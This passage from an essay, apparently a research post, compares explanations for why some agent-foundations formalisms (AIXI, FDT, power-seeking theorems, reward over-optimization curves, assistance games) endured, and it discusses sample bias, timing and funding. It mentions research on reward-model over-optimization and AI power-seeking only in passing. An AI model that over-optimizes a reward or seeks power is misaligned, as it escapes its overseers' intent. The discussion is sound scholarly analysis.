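In the post series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 calls the demand for empirical grounding "a meaningless valley of compromise" and argues that either there is a self-contained theory of agency, which needs no experiments, or there is no such field. Work on the world-model theorem suggests otherwise. Richens and colleagues proved it mathematically, then found by experiment that their procedure also worked for agents not covered by the theorem's guarantee.

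Some weeks after Altair's post appeared, Ngo commented that he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something very close to the realism he had once criticized. He gave no argument for the change, so his comment adds little evidence either way.

### Few cases, judged in hindsight

Only seven of the eight formalisms are old enough to test the survival claim, since the world-model theorem dates from 2025. Four of the seven are tools and three are designs. Even if both doubtful cases had been designs, that would be weak evidence for the claim, because two formalisms picked at random from the seven would both be designs one time in seven.

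The sample is also biased because people remember the tools that worked. A diagram or taxonomy that nobody took up is unlikely to appear in a comparison like this one, whereas famous designs appear even after they fall out of use.

Timing is a further problem, because Hutter could not have fitted AIXI to language models in 2003, whereas Gao and colleagues studied such models directly. Someone who devises a formalism for existing systems can choose assumptions that those systems satisfy, so its success over the next few years shows that the systems haven't changed much rather than that weak assumptions make formalisms last.

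Researchers also move between topics for their own reasons, as MIRI's did in 2016. According to Rice and Manheim, Dai, who invented UDT, said in 2012 that he had stopped working on decision theory partly because it might advance AI capabilities more than safety. Funding could matter as well, since a company that trains language models has much more reason to pay for work on reward models than on UDT. Without figures for who paid for what, we can't tell how much of the difference funding explains.

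### Cases that separate the explanations

The over-optimization curves rest on weak assumptions, support only modest claims and came with measurements, so every explanation accounts for them and other cases are more informative. The power-seeking theorems now rest on a much weaker assumption than in 2019, but they also apply to a robot that picks rooms at random, and the weaker assumption has not clearly made them more useful. This counts against the claim that weaker assumptions explain which formalisms lasted. Functional decision theory (FDT) also counts against it, because language models made FDT more relevant even though it still lacks a definition it needs.

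The history of assistance games supports the measurement explanation, at least for their use in training, because that use grew when researchers could solve larger games. That explanation doesn't work for AIXI, whose history fits better with the idea that a formalism lasts if people can still use it for something, even something its inventor didn't have in mind.

Future experiments could separate the explanations further. Researchers could put the termite letter to language models in unfamiliar forms, so that a model can't repeat a published answer. If they then began to use FDT to interpret the results, with its assumptions unchanged, measurement would seem to have been the main obstacle. If its use grew only after someone defined logical counterfactuals, the missing definition would be the better explanation. If researchers had both the experiments and the definition and still ignored FDT,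 its subject might matter less to them than its supporters think.
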